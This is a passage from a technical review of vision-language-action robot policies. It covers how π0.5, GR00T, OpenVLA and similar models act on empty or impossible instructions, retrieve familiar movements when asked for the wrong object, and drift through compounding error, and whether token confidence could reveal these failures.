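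However, when the instruction named a different task that was possible, the two checkpoints completed it in 92% and 96% of episodes. With an empty instruction and the same starting states, they completed that task in only 3% and 5%. The instruction determined which task they performed but did not affect whether they started.

The information argument can explain this combination. The ten tasks require different movements, so using the instruction to identify the task can greatly improve a policy's predictions. But in every demonstration, movement follows the instruction (some datasets even leave out motionless steps), so the instruction couldn't help the policy predict whether to start moving during training.

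### Blocking, telling and training a robot to stay still

The simplest safeguard is to block all movement when the instruction is empty. Jang and colleagues calculated its effect from the recorded episodes. For π0.5, it would have prevented 188 unrequested tasks under the empty instruction, but it would have let through 180 under "do something" and 173 under "xxx". It also can't detect an impossible request.

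Their first remedy was to put the sentence "if no task is given do not move" before the instruction. This never kept any of the six checkpoints still, and NVIDIA's GR00T, Fast-WAM and Evo-1 completed more unrequested tasks with the sentence than without it. With valid instructions, it cut SmolVLA's success from 75.5% to 1.0% and Fast-WAM's from 95.5% to 82.0%. The policies seem to have treated the sentence as part of the task description. The test used only one wording, but nothing in the policies' training would have taught them to treat such a sentence as a condition.

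The second remedy added examples of staying still. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned GR00T on 200 demonstrations, replacing 15% of the instructions with an empty string, one of eight neutral sentences, or random letters, and setting the correct movement to zero in those cases. They trained three versions with different random seeds. None of them completed a task in 1,800 episodes with empty, neutral or meaningless input, and success on valid instructions hardly changed.

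Avoiding the objects was easier than staying still. Small movements added up over 300 steps, so the arm often drifted more than 5 cm. Across the types of input without a task, the first version stayed within that limit in 87.5% to 100% of episodes, compared with 1% to 57% for the second and 25% to 81% for the third.

The training had no effect on requests for absent objects. All three versions started moving every time and completed a task in 66% to 70% of episodes. The information argument would also predict this. When 15% of samples call for stillness, a policy trained on likelihood can reduce its loss by up to 0.42 nats by using the instruction to predict whether to move. (GR00T's loss uses a different scale.) But a network can achieve the full reduction by learning to recognise blank, irrelevant and garbled text. No training sample paired a well-formed but impossible request with stillness,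 so comparing the request with the scene would not have reduced the loss further.

*RationalVLA* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to what that comparison requires. A language model placed above the movement policy can emit a special token to reject a defective instruction based on the current image. If training includes the same request in scenes where it is possible and scenes where it isn't, the model can't correctly decide whether to reject it from the type of sentence alone.

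### Comparing the movement with and without the instruction

Jang and colleagues' third remedy, a gate, doesn't change the policy. Before the robot moves, the policy generates one chunk of movements for the given instruction and another for an empty one, from the same image and the same random noise. If the two are nearly identical, the gate holds the arm still for the whole episode. Otherwise the policy proceeds. The distance between the chunks is

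$$d=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left\lVert\frac{a_k(\ell)-a_k(\varnothing)}{s}\right\rVert$$

where $K$ is the number of steps, $a_k$ is the movement at step $k$, $\varnothing$ is the empty instruction, and $s$ contains the typical variation of each dimension of the movement.

To set the threshold, the researchers measured how much a policy's movements vary by chance. They gave the policy the same image and instruction ten times with different noise and measured the distance between every pair of results. Repeating this for 50 starting states gave 2,250 distances, and they set the threshold so that 95% of the distances fell below it.

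For their own version of GR00T, the threshold was 1.18. The median distance was 0.23 for "do something", 0.18 for "xxx" and 2.67 for valid instructions, so the gate could easily separate valid instructions from the other two. The next table gives results for all six checkpoints in per cent, with the range of rates over the empty, neutral and meaningless instructions in the last column. Empty instructions are easy to detect because $d$ is then zero by definition.

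| Checkpoint | Success without gate | Success with gate | Stayed still when it should |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA's version | 96.0 | 97.0 | 99.0–100 |
| GR00T N1.7, fine-tuned by the team | 92.5 | 91.5 | 98.5–100 |
| π0.5 | 96.0 | 73.5 | 66.0–100 |
| SmolVLA | 75.5 | 67.5 | 100 |
| Fast-WAM | 95.5 | 95.5 | 96.0–100 |
| Evo-1 | 92.0 | 87.5 | 100 |

The gate measures how much the instruction affects the policy's next movement, which token confidence does not. A policy can be confident in a movement because the instruction calls for it or because it always makes that movement in this kitchen. In the second case, removing the instruction changes little, so $d$ is small no matter how confident the policy is.

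π0.5 shows the weakness of this approach. The gate blocked 22% of its valid instructions, most of them from three tasks. One of these was its default task. If a policy already puts the bowl on the plate when it receives no instruction, then asking it to do so barely changes the movement, and the gate treats a valid request as if it were empty. The gate also let through 34% of the "xxx" episodes, most of which ended in a completed task. A meaningless string can evidently alter the movement without specifying a task.

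For the same reason, the gate would work poorly in scenes with only one task. OpenVLA-OFT ignores the instruction on LIBERO-Object, so the two movements would be almost the same and the gate would stop the robot even when the instruction was correct. Jang and colleagues tested the gate only on LIBERO-Goal, and only with valid, empty, neutral and meaningless instructions, so its effect on impossible ones is unknown. It would probably let many of them through, since words like "cabinet" and "bowl" are likely to change the movement whether or not the request makes sense.

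The comparison also has to happen at the start. On the first image, only 11% of pairs of valid instructions led to movements closer together than the threshold. By step 75, when the team's version of GR00T had usually touched an object, 95% did. Swapping one valid instruction for another then made little difference, which is consistent with the information argument because the scene already showed which task was under way.

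Fang and colleagues use the same difference to steer the robot. They start from the movement for an empty instruction and add an exaggerated version of the change that the real instruction makes:

$$a=a(\varnothing)+\omega\,[a(\ell)-a(\varnothing)],\qquad \omega>1$$

In familiar scenes with unfamiliar requests, this raised the share of attempts in which π0.5 touched the requested object from 30.8% to 40.5%. For OpenVLA-OFT, the share rose only from 4.7% to 5.8%, probably because the instruction had so little effect that there was hardly anything to amplify.

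### What token probabilities might show

An autoregressive policy would allow a more sensitive version of the gate's test. For the chosen tokens $u$, one could compute

$$g=\ln p(u\mid v,\ell)-\ln p(u\mid v,\varnothing)$$

If a token has probability 0.97 with both the real instruction and an empty one, the policy is confident but $g=0$. If the probability is 0.40 with the real instruction and 0.04 with the empty one, the policy is unsure, yet $g=2.30$ because the instruction made the token ten times as likely. Lian and colleagues add a related log ratio to their flow-matching policy's training objective to reward movements that depend on the instruction. The policy's success rate on SimplerEnv, a simulated benchmark whose scenes look different from the training data, rose from 55.2% to 66.5%.

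No published study appears to report token entropy for OpenVLA or π0-FAST under an empty, meaningless or impossible instruction. As with missed grasps, the entropy can't be inferred from the robot's behaviour. If OpenVLA gave a first movement towards the bowl a probability of 0.15 and each of nine others about 0.094, it would move towards the bowl every time, but the entropy would be 2.29, just below the maximum of 2.30 for ten options.

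Even if entropy is high at first, it may fall to normal levels once the gripper has picked up the bowl, because the image then resembles demonstrations of the bowl tasks. A monitor might therefore have only the first second or so to detect that the instruction was meaningless, and averaging entropy over the whole rollout could hide the high initial values.

Several studies have given token-based policies relevant instructions, but they measured behaviour rather than token probabilities. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested OpenVLA, π0-FAST and six other models on instructions with false premises, using 14,530 rollouts per model. *RobustVLA* (2025) tested the same two token-based policies with altered words and sentences and with misleading prompts. *The Human-VLA Communication Gap* (Xu and Wu, 2026) studied instructions people might naturally give, such as "Put the yellow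 mug and the blue cup away", which leaves out the destination. Its main policy, π0.5, coped fairly well when it had to work out which object a description referred to, but struggled when the instruction left out part of the task. π0-FAST followed the same trend. Recording the token probabilities in any of these experiments would show whether the policy became less confident when it lacked the information it needed.

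Huang and colleagues included token probability as a baseline when they evaluated VLAConf, their familiarity-based method, and tested VLAConf's robustness on LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus. But both benchmarks change much more than the instruction, so an overall score can't isolate the effect of meaningless words. Another baseline repeats the request with different prompts and measures how well the action tokens agree. A policy that ignores the instruction would produce the same tokens for every prompt, so this baseline would rate it highly reliable.

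## Reaching for the wrong object

A policy that ignores its instruction will take the wrong object whenever someone asks for something new, but policies that respond to the instruction also make this mistake. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) asked the flow-matching policy π0.5 to put a plate on the cabinet instead of the usual bowl. It grasped the bowl cleanly and put it there, moving much as it had in its demonstrations. They argue that the instruction retrieves a familiar movement and vision only adjusts how the arm carries it out, so the policy uses both inputs but doesn't combine them to decide where to go.

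### Finding an object or looking up a movement

Chen and colleagues compare two idealised policies. Write $s$ for the scene, $\ell$ for the instruction and $a$ for the movement. A grounded policy works out what the instruction refers to, $r(\ell)$, finds it in the current scene, and moves accordingly:

$$\pi_{\text{ground}}(a\mid s,\ell)=\pi\big(a\mid g(s,r(\ell))\big)$$

A lookup policy finds the training instruction $\ell_j$ closest to the new one and produces the movement that went with it:

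$$\pi_{\text{lookup}}(a\mid s,\ell)=\pi\big(a\mid k(\ell)\big),\qquad k(\ell)=\arg\min_j\, d\big(f(\ell),f(\ell_j)\big)$$

Here $f$ turns an instruction into a vector and $d$ measures the distance between vectors. The lookup doesn't use the scene. If the milk was on the left in every demonstration, the lookup policy reaches left when told to "pick up the milk". The grounded policy also reaches left, because the milk is there. The two differ only when the milk is somewhere else, which no demonstration shows.

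For a token policy, the imitation loss puts a number on this. The most that locating the object can take off the loss is the last section's information measure with the scene and the instruction exchanged:

$$I(a;s\mid\ell)=H(a\mid\ell)-H(a\mid s,\ell)$$

If the milk is always on the left, a grounded policy predicts the direction no better than a lookup policy, however many demonstrations there are. If the milk were on the right in half of them, a lookup policy would give each direction a probability of 0.5 and have a loss of 0.69 nats on each choice of direction, while a grounded policy could have zero loss. Chen and colleagues derive the equivalent result for flow matching, where the direction that the network learns hardly depends on the scene if the instruction nearly determines the demonstrated movement.

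Starting positions in LIBERO vary slightly, so a policy that only looked up a location would miss some grasps. A policy can fix this by looking up the location and then correcting towards whatever object is there.

### What π0.5 did in 381 altered tasks

To see what policies do when they fail, Chen and colleagues changed the verb, object, destination or object positions in LIBERO tasks. An annotator compared each π0.5 rollout with the original task, the changed task and the other demonstrated tasks.

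| What the robot did | Rollouts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the original task's movement | 200 | 52% |
| Followed another demonstrated task's movement | 59 | 15% |
| Combined parts of familiar movements | 5 | 1% |
| Carried out the changed task, fully or nearly | 101 | 27% |
| Collapsed without a coherent movement | 16 | 4% |

In total, 69% of the rollouts matched a familiar behaviour. The share rises to 87% without the 90 probes in which the change was mild enough that a familiar movement could still work. A second annotator labelled 117 rollouts and agreed in 91% of them on whether the behaviour was familiar. The percentages depend on which alterations the researchers chose, so they don't estimate how often the policy would fail in ordinary use.

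The best behavioural evidence that the instruction matters is that the policy sometimes switches to another task when the instruction changes. When the researchers changed several parts of a LIBERO-Goal instruction at once, π0.5 carried out a different demonstrated task in 21 of 30 rollouts. But some of these switches could be the default behaviour that Jang and colleagues saw under empty instructions.

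Tests on LIBERO-Object separated choosing a target from tracking it, using the same instruction throughout. When the researchers moved the target by 10 cm, π0.5 followed it in 25 of 30 rollouts. When they swapped the target with another object, the policy still reached for the target's old position in 25 of 30. They then combined the two changes, placing the wrong object 10 cm from the target's old position, and the gripper went to that object in all nine attempts. If the policy had been replaying a fixed motion, the gripper would have closed at the old position, so vision must have guided the last few centimetres of the reach.

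The token policy π0-FAST also adjusts its reach when an object has moved a short distance. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) moved a bowl, a block of cream cheese and a wine bottle and left their old places empty. π0-FAST first closed its gripper on the requested object in 80% of episodes when the object had moved less than 20 cm, in 50% at 20 to 30 cm, and in 3% beyond 30 cm.

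Chen and colleagues also describe a fault in LIBERO-PRO's released evaluation code. When the benchmark changed the task, the code still gave the policy the original instruction, while the simulator scored the new task. Even a policy that followed its instruction perfectly would have failed, so scores near zero on changed tasks are not reliable evidence that a policy memorised movements. With the fault corrected, π0.5 succeeded in 11% to 53% of attempts at changed tasks, depending on the suite, compared with 92% to 99% on the originals. The fault doesn't affect the tests that exchange objects, because their instructions don't change. π0.5 succeeded in 9% to 47% of attempts at those tests.

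### Familiar scenes and familiar names

Another explanation is that the scene itself triggers the task that usually went with it, as Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Encoded but Not in Control*. They left LIBERO-Object scenes unchanged but asked for a different object that was visible and within reach. They tested π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and two models that also learn to predict video, all of which produce continuous movements. The models went to the scene's original target in 87% to 98% of attempts and to the named object in at most 13%. On a real robot, π0.5 went to the original target in 81% of attempts and GR00T in 94%.

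The retrieval account and this one predict different mistakes. Suppose a scene is normally paired with a request for soup, but someone asks for milk. The arm will go to the soup if the scene determines the movement, or to where the milk stood in the milk demonstrations, whatever is there now, if the name does. Zhang and colleagues chose five combinations of scene and request for which the two predicted places differed and the requested object was at neither. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the gripper first closed at each place.

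| Policy | Usual target of the scene | Usual place of the named object | Named object | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 83.5 | 15 | 0 | 1.5 |
| π0 | 0 | 98.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| π0-FAST | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0 | 3 |
| π0.5 | 18 | 78.5 | 1 | 2.5 |

Each account therefore describes some of the policies. π0-FAST matters most for token confidence because it is the only token policy in the table. In 191 of 200 episodes, it responded to the object's name by moving its gripper to a familiar place where something else stood. When Zhang and colleagues instead swapped the requested object with another and kept the instruction the same, π0-FAST closed its gripper at the old place in 199 of 200 episodes. Other token policies also do badly on such swaps. Dalal and colleagues report success rates of 0% for MolmoAct and 5.4% for VLA-0, although those figures don't show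 where the arm went.

The studies disagree about π0.5. In one study it mostly went to the place associated with the named object, and in another it mostly went to the scene's original target. Xie and Alanwar found a mixture. LIBERO-Object's layout may explain part of the disagreement, because targets can stand in only two places. If the milk and the soup normally share a place, an arm that goes to the milk's usual place in the soup's scene will pick up the soup and appear to have gone for the original target. Differences between fine-tuned checkpoints could explain the rest.

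### Redirecting the arm from inside the network

Jiang and colleagues found that a simple classifier could identify the requested object almost perfectly from the hidden features of π0.5 and GR00T, even though the policies rarely reached for it. But the classifier used features at the positions of the instruction's words, where the object's name enters the network, so its success doesn't show that the name had reached the part that generates movements.

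Chen and colleagues examined 45 LIBERO-Goal rollouts in which an altered instruction had made π0.5 carry out another familiar task. For each altered instruction, they computed the features that π0.5's action generator reads and compared them with the features for the ten original instructions in the same scene. In 34 of the 45 cases, the closest original instruction was the one for the task the robot carried out. Comparing the wording alone identified that task in 22 cases. A fixed default task wouldn't produce this pattern, so at least some of the switches depended on the instruction.

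They then replaced these features, at every call to the policy, with ones computed from another task's instruction and first image. They tried 50 pairs of LIBERO-Object tasks, with four rollouts each. The arm ended nearer the other task's object in 109 of the 200 rollouts with replaced features and in none of the 200 controls. None of the rollouts with replaced features completed the original task, but all the controls did.

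The replaced features therefore help determine where the arm goes. But the experiment doesn't isolate the instruction, because the replacement also contained an image from the other task, and the arm may have headed for the object's position in that image. The frozen image might also explain why none of the 200 rollouts completed the other task, since the policy no longer received a current view through these features. In a single-step version, the researchers kept the image fixed and changed only the instruction used to compute the features. The predicted movement still shifted towards the substituted task's demonstrations. Its alignment with them was 0.44, compared with 0.18 for the other tasks, on a scale where 1 means the same direction.

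Zhang and colleagues separated two routes by which the instruction affects π0.5's movements. In one, the instruction reaches the parts of the network that process the image, which lets them mark the named object. In the other, it goes directly to the action generator. They blocked each route in 200 episodes in which the target had changed places.

Without blocking, π0.5 reached for the moved target in 29 episodes. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, while blocking the direct route raised it to 64. In unchanged scenes, π0.5 still reached the right object in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct route blocked. So the image influences which object π0.5 chooses, although the instruction's direct effect usually outweighs the image's influence. Chen and colleagues' claim that vision only adjusts execution is therefore too strong for this policy.

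A policy may also fail to locate the object. Dalal and colleagues trained a real robot arm to pick up a green mug, using a policy that produces continuous movements. When asked for the pink mug beside it, the arm reached for the green one 90% of the time. They think fine-tuning erased the network's knowledge of colour. The result could have another explanation, because the training never required the policy to choose between colours.

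Attention within the network gives some evidence of whether a policy has located an object. When Zhang and colleagues moved an object, the attention from its name to its new position was 6.4 times the image average in π0.5, but only 1.2 times in π0-FAST. Attention is an indirect measure, but these results suggest that π0.5 often located the moved object and still went elsewhere, while π0-FAST may not have located it.

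### Grasping anything and grasping the named object

Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026), in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, measured separately how often a robot grasped the named object and how often it grasped anything. They put an apple, an orange, a mug, a marker and a Rubik's cube on a simulated tabletop and trained policies on requests to grasp one of them. In the easiest version, each object stayed within its own 4 by 6 cm region. The regions grew in later versions, until any object could be anywhere on the tabletop. The table gives percentages for the flow-matching policy SmolVLA, each from 100 episodes.

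| Placement of objects | Held the named object at the end | Grasped any object | Ended within 5 cm of the named object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small regions | 90 | 98 | 100 |
| Medium regions | 37 | 48 | 93 |
| Large regions | 41 | 50 | 100 |
| Anywhere | 2 | 12 | 4 |
| Small regions, familiar pairings | 44 | 57 | 100 |
| Small regions, new pairings | 0 | 31 | 2 |

Emukpere and colleagues conclude that the policies keep their grasping skill but lose the link between the name and the object. The first three rows don't support this conclusion very well. The arm nearly always ended beside the right object, and failed attempts with a wrong grasp can't exceed 8 to 11 points, the gap between the first two columns. Most of the drop from 90% to about 40% therefore came from failing to grasp the correct object.

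The last two rows are better evidence. In this test, each object appeared in three of five regions during training and in the other two only at test time. When objects were in their new regions, the robot grasped something in 31% of episodes but never ended up with the named object. The arm ended near that object in only 2% of episodes, so nearly all of those grasps were probably of the wrong object.

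SmolVLA must have used the image as well as the object's name to decide where to reach. Each object had appeared in three places, so the name alone didn't determine the location, yet the arm always ended near the right object in familiar pairings. The model seems to have learned particular combinations of name and layout instead of a general way to find an object.

When objects could be anywhere, locating the target would have helped SmolVLA match the demonstrations, but it still didn't learn to do so. It succeeded in 2% of attempts with 10,000 demonstrations and 1% with 100,000. Even with a single object on the table, it succeeded in only 15%, so choosing among objects wasn't the only difficulty.

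### Retraining as a test of the cause

If policies look up movements because the demonstrations permit it, training on demonstrations where the same instruction requires different movements in different scenes should help. Chen and colleagues tested this on a real UR5e arm with 400 demonstrations per model. One model was trained on a single layout. The others were trained on four layouts that required different reaches for the same instruction. For the final version, each training update also included two demonstrations with the same instruction but different movements.

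| Training | Familiar positions | Unseen positions |
|---|---|---|
| One layout | 40/40 | 3/40 |
| Four layouts | 37/40 | 30/40 |
| Four layouts, paired in each update | 37/40 | 35/40 |

Success at unseen positions rose from 8% to 88% with the same number of demonstrations, which rules out a simple shortage of data as the cause of the failures. The result is weaker evidence for retrieval, because four layouts also cover more of the table, and wider coverage should help under almost any explanation of the failures.

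The simulated tasks provide a more specific test. The retraining data varied the position of destinations, but every LIBERO-Spatial instruction still named the same black bowl. If π0.5 learns only the distinctions that its demonstrations require, retraining should improve its performance on new destinations but not on new objects, which is what happened. Given a new destination, the original π0.5 still completed the old placement in 29 of 30 rollouts, while the retrained version did so in 3. Given a new object name, both versions still picked up the bowl.

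The scene also has to show which movement is correct. In an early version, Chen and colleagues mirrored LIBERO-Object scenes front to back, which changed the required reach but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. Success on the original tasks fell from 94% to 24%. Mirroring left to right avoided the problem.

Many failures remained after retraining. In a comparison with matched training, retraining raised π0.5's average success from 36% to 59% when objects changed places, and from 21% to 28% when the task changed.

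### Why a retrieved movement should look confident

None of these studies reports token probabilities for a reach towards the wrong object, and most of the policies they tested don't produce token probabilities. When Emukpere and colleagues call the failed motions smooth and confident, they are describing how the motions look. The confidence of a token policy that retrieves movements has to be inferred from its training objective.

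If the instruction alone selects the movement, the probability of each action token depends on the retrieved task and the tokens already chosen:

$$p(u_d\mid u_1,\dots,u_{d-1},s,\ell)=p(u_d\mid u_1,\dots,u_{d-1},k(\ell))$$

The policy then has the same token entropy as when it successfully carries out the retrieved task. Suppose 48 of 50 demonstrators began the milk task by moving left and the other two moved right. A well-trained policy gives "left" a probability of 0.96, for an entropy of 0.17. It gives the same 0.96 when the milk has moved and soup is in its place. The rest of the rollout can also look normal, because the gripper closes on a real object and carries it to the basket, much as in a demonstration. An observer who knows the request can see the mistake, but the mistake may not lower the probability of any token.

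Real policies are more complicated than this model, and their entropy could rise for several reasons. The lookup formula always picks one nearest instruction, even if a new instruction is almost equally close to two. A real network might instead give the first movement of each task a probability near 0.5, for an entropy of 0.69. As with a meaningless instruction, the entropy could return to normal once the arm has started one of the tasks.

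Entropy could also rise if the policy has located the moved object. Suppose the name favours left by 100 to 1, while the image favours right by 10 to 1. If these odds multiply, left is still favoured by 10 to 1, so its probability is 0.91 and the entropy is 0.30. If both had favoured left, its probability would have been 0.999 and the entropy 0.01. The arm goes left in both cases, but the token probabilities are less concentrated when the name and image conflict.

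By this reasoning, a token policy that fails to locate objects could be more confident in its wrong reaches than one that locates them but has that information overridden. The attention measurements suggest that π0-FAST fails to locate objects, so its 191 misdirected reaches are good candidates for confident failures. An unfamiliar layout could still have made its token probabilities less sharp, and checking this would require the recorded probabilities.

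Those probabilities would also need to be compared with probabilities from the right task. A robot that picks up soup when asked for milk is doing something close to a soup task. If π0-FAST normally assigns lower probabilities to its actions when it grasps soup than when it grasps milk, an alarm calibrated on successful milk rollouts might go off even though the probabilities for this grasp were as high as they ever are with soup.

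## Drift, freezing and repeated motions

In many failed rollouts, the robot does not complete even a wrong task. The arm drifts off course a few millimetres at a time, stops in mid-air, or repeats one motion until time runs out. Such failures can begin with a mistake too small to notice, which leaves the robot in a position slightly different from any in the demonstrations.

### How small errors add up

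Suppose a policy departs from the demonstrator's choice in 1% of steps, and the errors are independent. The chance of completing 200 steps without an error is $0.99^{200}$, or about 0.13, so about 87% of 200-step rollouts contain at least one error.

The cost of an error depends on whether the robot gets back on course. If it always does so at the next step, a rollout has $\varepsilon T$ wrong steps on average, where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate and $T$ the number of steps. That makes 2 wrong steps here. If it never does, every step after the first error is wrong too, and the average becomes

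$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\right]\approx 114$$

For very small error rates the sum is close to $\varepsilon T^2/2$. At an error rate of 0.01%, for example, a robot that never recovers averages 2 wrong steps, compared with 0.02 for one that recovers at once.

This growth is known as compounding error. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved an upper bound on it that is quadratic in the length of the task. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the bound as

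$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+\varepsilon T^2$$

Here $J$ is the expected total cost of a rollout, with a cost of at most 1 per step, $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi^*$ is the demonstrator. Some problems do show quadratic growth. In the example above, however, the bound allows an extra cost of 400, twice the maximum total for a 200-step rollout, so it is informative only at error rates below 0.5%.

The $\varepsilon$ in this bound is the error rate in states that the demonstrator reaches. Ross and colleagues also give a linear bound, $J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+u\,\varepsilon T$, in which $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in states that the policy itself reaches. The factor $u$ is the most that one mistake can add to the cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If the demonstrator can always get back on course within five steps, $u$ is about 5, and a 1% error rate adds at most 10 to the cost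 over 200 steps. If the mistake knocks a bottle off the table, $u$ may be as large as the number of steps left in the task.

DAgger aims to lower the error rate in the states that the policy reaches. It lets the policy act, asks an expert for the right action in each of those states, adds the answers to the training data, and retrains the policy. After several rounds, the data include states that the policy's own mistakes lead to, which recorded demonstrations alone don't provide.

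The quadratic penalty isn't inevitable even without such corrections. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed training with the log loss, which is the imitation loss of token policies. For $n$ demonstrations and a finite set $\Pi$ of candidate policies, they show that the extra cost is at most of the order of

$$\frac{T\ln|\Pi|}{n}$$

which is linear in $T$. If only final success counts, $T$ drops out altogether. Longer demonstrations create more opportunities for error, but they also contain more evidence. A policy that disagrees with the expert in 0.1% of steps disagrees somewhere in 18% of 200-step demonstrations, so training has more chances to reject it.

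The result assumes that the candidate policies include the expert's rule, that the same network acts at every step, and that the expert is deterministic. If each step has a separate network, the $T^2$ growth returns. If the expert is stochastic, quadratic growth is unavoidable in general, although Foster and colleagues recover linear growth when mistakes are recoverable in a suitable sense. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap between the learned policy and the expert did not grow with task length.

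OpenVLA meets some of these conditions, since it trains one network on the log loss. But human demonstrators vary, and they act on what they remember. If a demonstrator skips a drawer because she has already looked in it, a policy can't compute her choice from the current image alone.

### Discrete tokens on a continuous arm

Theoretical results are much worse for continuous actions. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) constructed cases where disturbances die out by themselves and the expert is smooth and deterministic, yet any smooth, deterministic imitator makes larger errors during execution than on the expert's data, by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. If a deviation of 0.01 mm grew by 5% per step, it would reach 17 cm after 200 steps.

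The proof uses two systems that respond differently to the same command, each with its own expert. The demonstrations don't show which system the learner has, and each expert's corrections would destabilise the other system. Doing nothing would be safe but wouldn't imitate either expert. Any smooth policy that imitates them amplifies errors in one of the systems.

Simchowitz and colleagues also identify several ways to avoid exponential error growth. A policy can change its actions abruptly, execute a chunk of actions without a new observation, or use randomness that depends on the state. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of states also help. In simulations of one of their difficult systems, a diffusion policy drifted less than ordinary imitation with a squared-error loss, and executing four or eight actions at a time reduced the drift further. Even so, sending no commands at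 all eventually outperformed every learned policy. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) takes the result to mean that changing the learning procedure can't prevent exponential growth, and studies the two interventions in its title instead.

OpenVLA uses discrete outputs to control an arm that moves continuously. Cao and Xie (2026) analyse this combination in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*. Rounding movements to bins adds an error that more demonstrations can't remove. They show that the effect of this error grows only polynomially with the length of the task if the system is stable and the policy is smooth in a probabilistic sense, meaning that similar states mostly lead to the same actions.

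In the strongest version of their stability condition, the deviation after $t$ steps is at most

$$\sum_{k=1}^{t} C\,\eta^{\,t-k}\,e_k,\qquad 0<\eta<1$$

where $e_k$ is the error in the action at step $k$. With bins 0.2 mm wide, the rounding error is at most 0.1 mm. If $C=1$ and $\eta=0.9$, the total never exceeds 1 mm. Without any decay, 200 such errors in the same direction would add up to 2 cm, enough to miss a carrot.

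Both assumptions can fail in manipulation. A gripper that is 2 mm too far to the left may knock the carrot away instead of grasping it, turning a small deviation into a large one. And because OpenVLA always takes the most probable token, a tiny change in the image can switch its choice from left to right. Cao and Xie find that equal bins for actions still behave better than learned codes, which can be accurate on the demonstrations but lead to large errors elsewhere.

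### Why confidence can stay high off course

These theorems bound how far a robot can stray but don't predict its token probabilities along the way. The imitation loss sets no target for images outside the demonstrations, so the policy's behavior on those images depends on how the network generalizes.

Some networks extend them with growing confidence. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied image classifiers built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network is linear in pieces. Far enough out in almost any direction, the input stays within one piece, and the score for each class changes at a constant rate. Suppose there are two classes, and at distance $\alpha$ their scores are $2\alpha$ and $\alpha$. The probability of the leading class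 is

$$\frac{e^{2\alpha}}{e^{2\alpha}+e^{\alpha}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha}}$$

This is 0.73 at $\alpha=1$ and 0.993 at $\alpha=5$, and it approaches 1 as the input moves further from anything in the training data.

The theorem doesn't carry over directly to OpenVLA. Hein and colleagues point out that it requires unlimited inputs, whereas pixel values have a fixed range. OpenVLA's language model, Llama 2, also isn't a pure ReLU network, and it rescales its features before the output layer, which stops the scores from growing without limit. Hein and colleagues' measurements on ordinary images are more relevant, and the table gives the average probability of the chosen class.

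| Training images | Test images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.99 | 0.82 (letters) | 0.46 |
| House numbers | 0.98 | 0.73 (animals and vehicles) | 0.72 |
| Ten kinds of animal and vehicle | 0.95 | 0.76 (100 other categories) | 0.83 |

Confidence fell on unfamiliar images in every case, so it carried information about familiarity. But it stayed far above 0.10, the confidence of a ten-class classifier that assigns equal probability to each class. Training the network to give low confidence on noise reduced its confidence there to 0.10, but the animal-and-vehicle classifier's confidence on the 100 other categories stayed at 0.76. A drifting robot's camera shows the same table and arm from a slightly different position, so its images are much closer to the training images than noise is.

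A single network's entropy also leaves out, by design, uncertainty about which of many possible functions is the right one. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from randomness in the demonstrations. If ten policies were trained on the same demonstrations, six might give "left" a probability of 0.97 for an unfamiliar image, while four give "right" 0.97. Each policy would have an entropy of 0.13, but their averaged probabilities would have an entropy of 0.68. An operator running just one policy would see only the 0.13. The paper notes that entropy may still happen to rise away from the training data. Its experiments are on SmolVLA, which has no token probabilities.

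Drift is also gradual. If 224 pixels cover a metre of table, a deviation of 1 mm moves the gripper by less than a quarter of a pixel. The probabilities may change too little from one step to the next to trigger a monitor for sudden drops. Small changes can still add up. If confidence fell by 0.001 at every step, it would go from 0.95 to 0.75 in 200 steps, and a comparison with successful rollouts at the same stage could reveal the difference. The probabilities would show no sign of drift only if the network's predictions stayed as sharp at the new positions.

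Drift could lower a policy's confidence only briefly if the arm moves into positions covered by the training demonstrations. In a scene with several tasks, an arm that misses the drawer may end up above the stove, where it went in demonstrations of other tasks. Confidence might dip on the way and recover there, even though the robot is now further from finishing its task.

### When a policy treats its own choices as evidence

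An autoregressive policy conditions each token on those it has already chosen, so one wrong token changes the probabilities of later ones. Suppose demonstrators grasped mugs in two ways, moving either left with the hand level or right with the hand tilted. A particular mug requires the second grasp, but the policy gives "left" a probability of 0.6 and chooses it. It then gives "level" a probability of 0.99, because the two always went together in the demonstrations. The remaining tokens fit the mistake instead of correcting it. During training, the preceding tokens always came from a demonstrator, so the network never had to continue from its own mistakes.

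Ross and colleagues cite an example from Kääriäinen (2006) that shows how far this can go. A predictor learns to produce the next item in a sequence from the correct previous item, with an error rate of $\varepsilon$. When it has to use its own outputs instead, the expected number of mistakes over $T$ items can reach

$$\frac{T}{2}-\frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon}+\frac12$$

With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $T=200$, the formula gives 76 mistakes instead of 2. It applies to sequences built from two symbols in which each symbol determines the next, so one slip makes every later symbol wrong until another slip cancels it. After the slip, each wrong symbol still follows correctly from the one before, so the predictor can give it a probability of 0.99.

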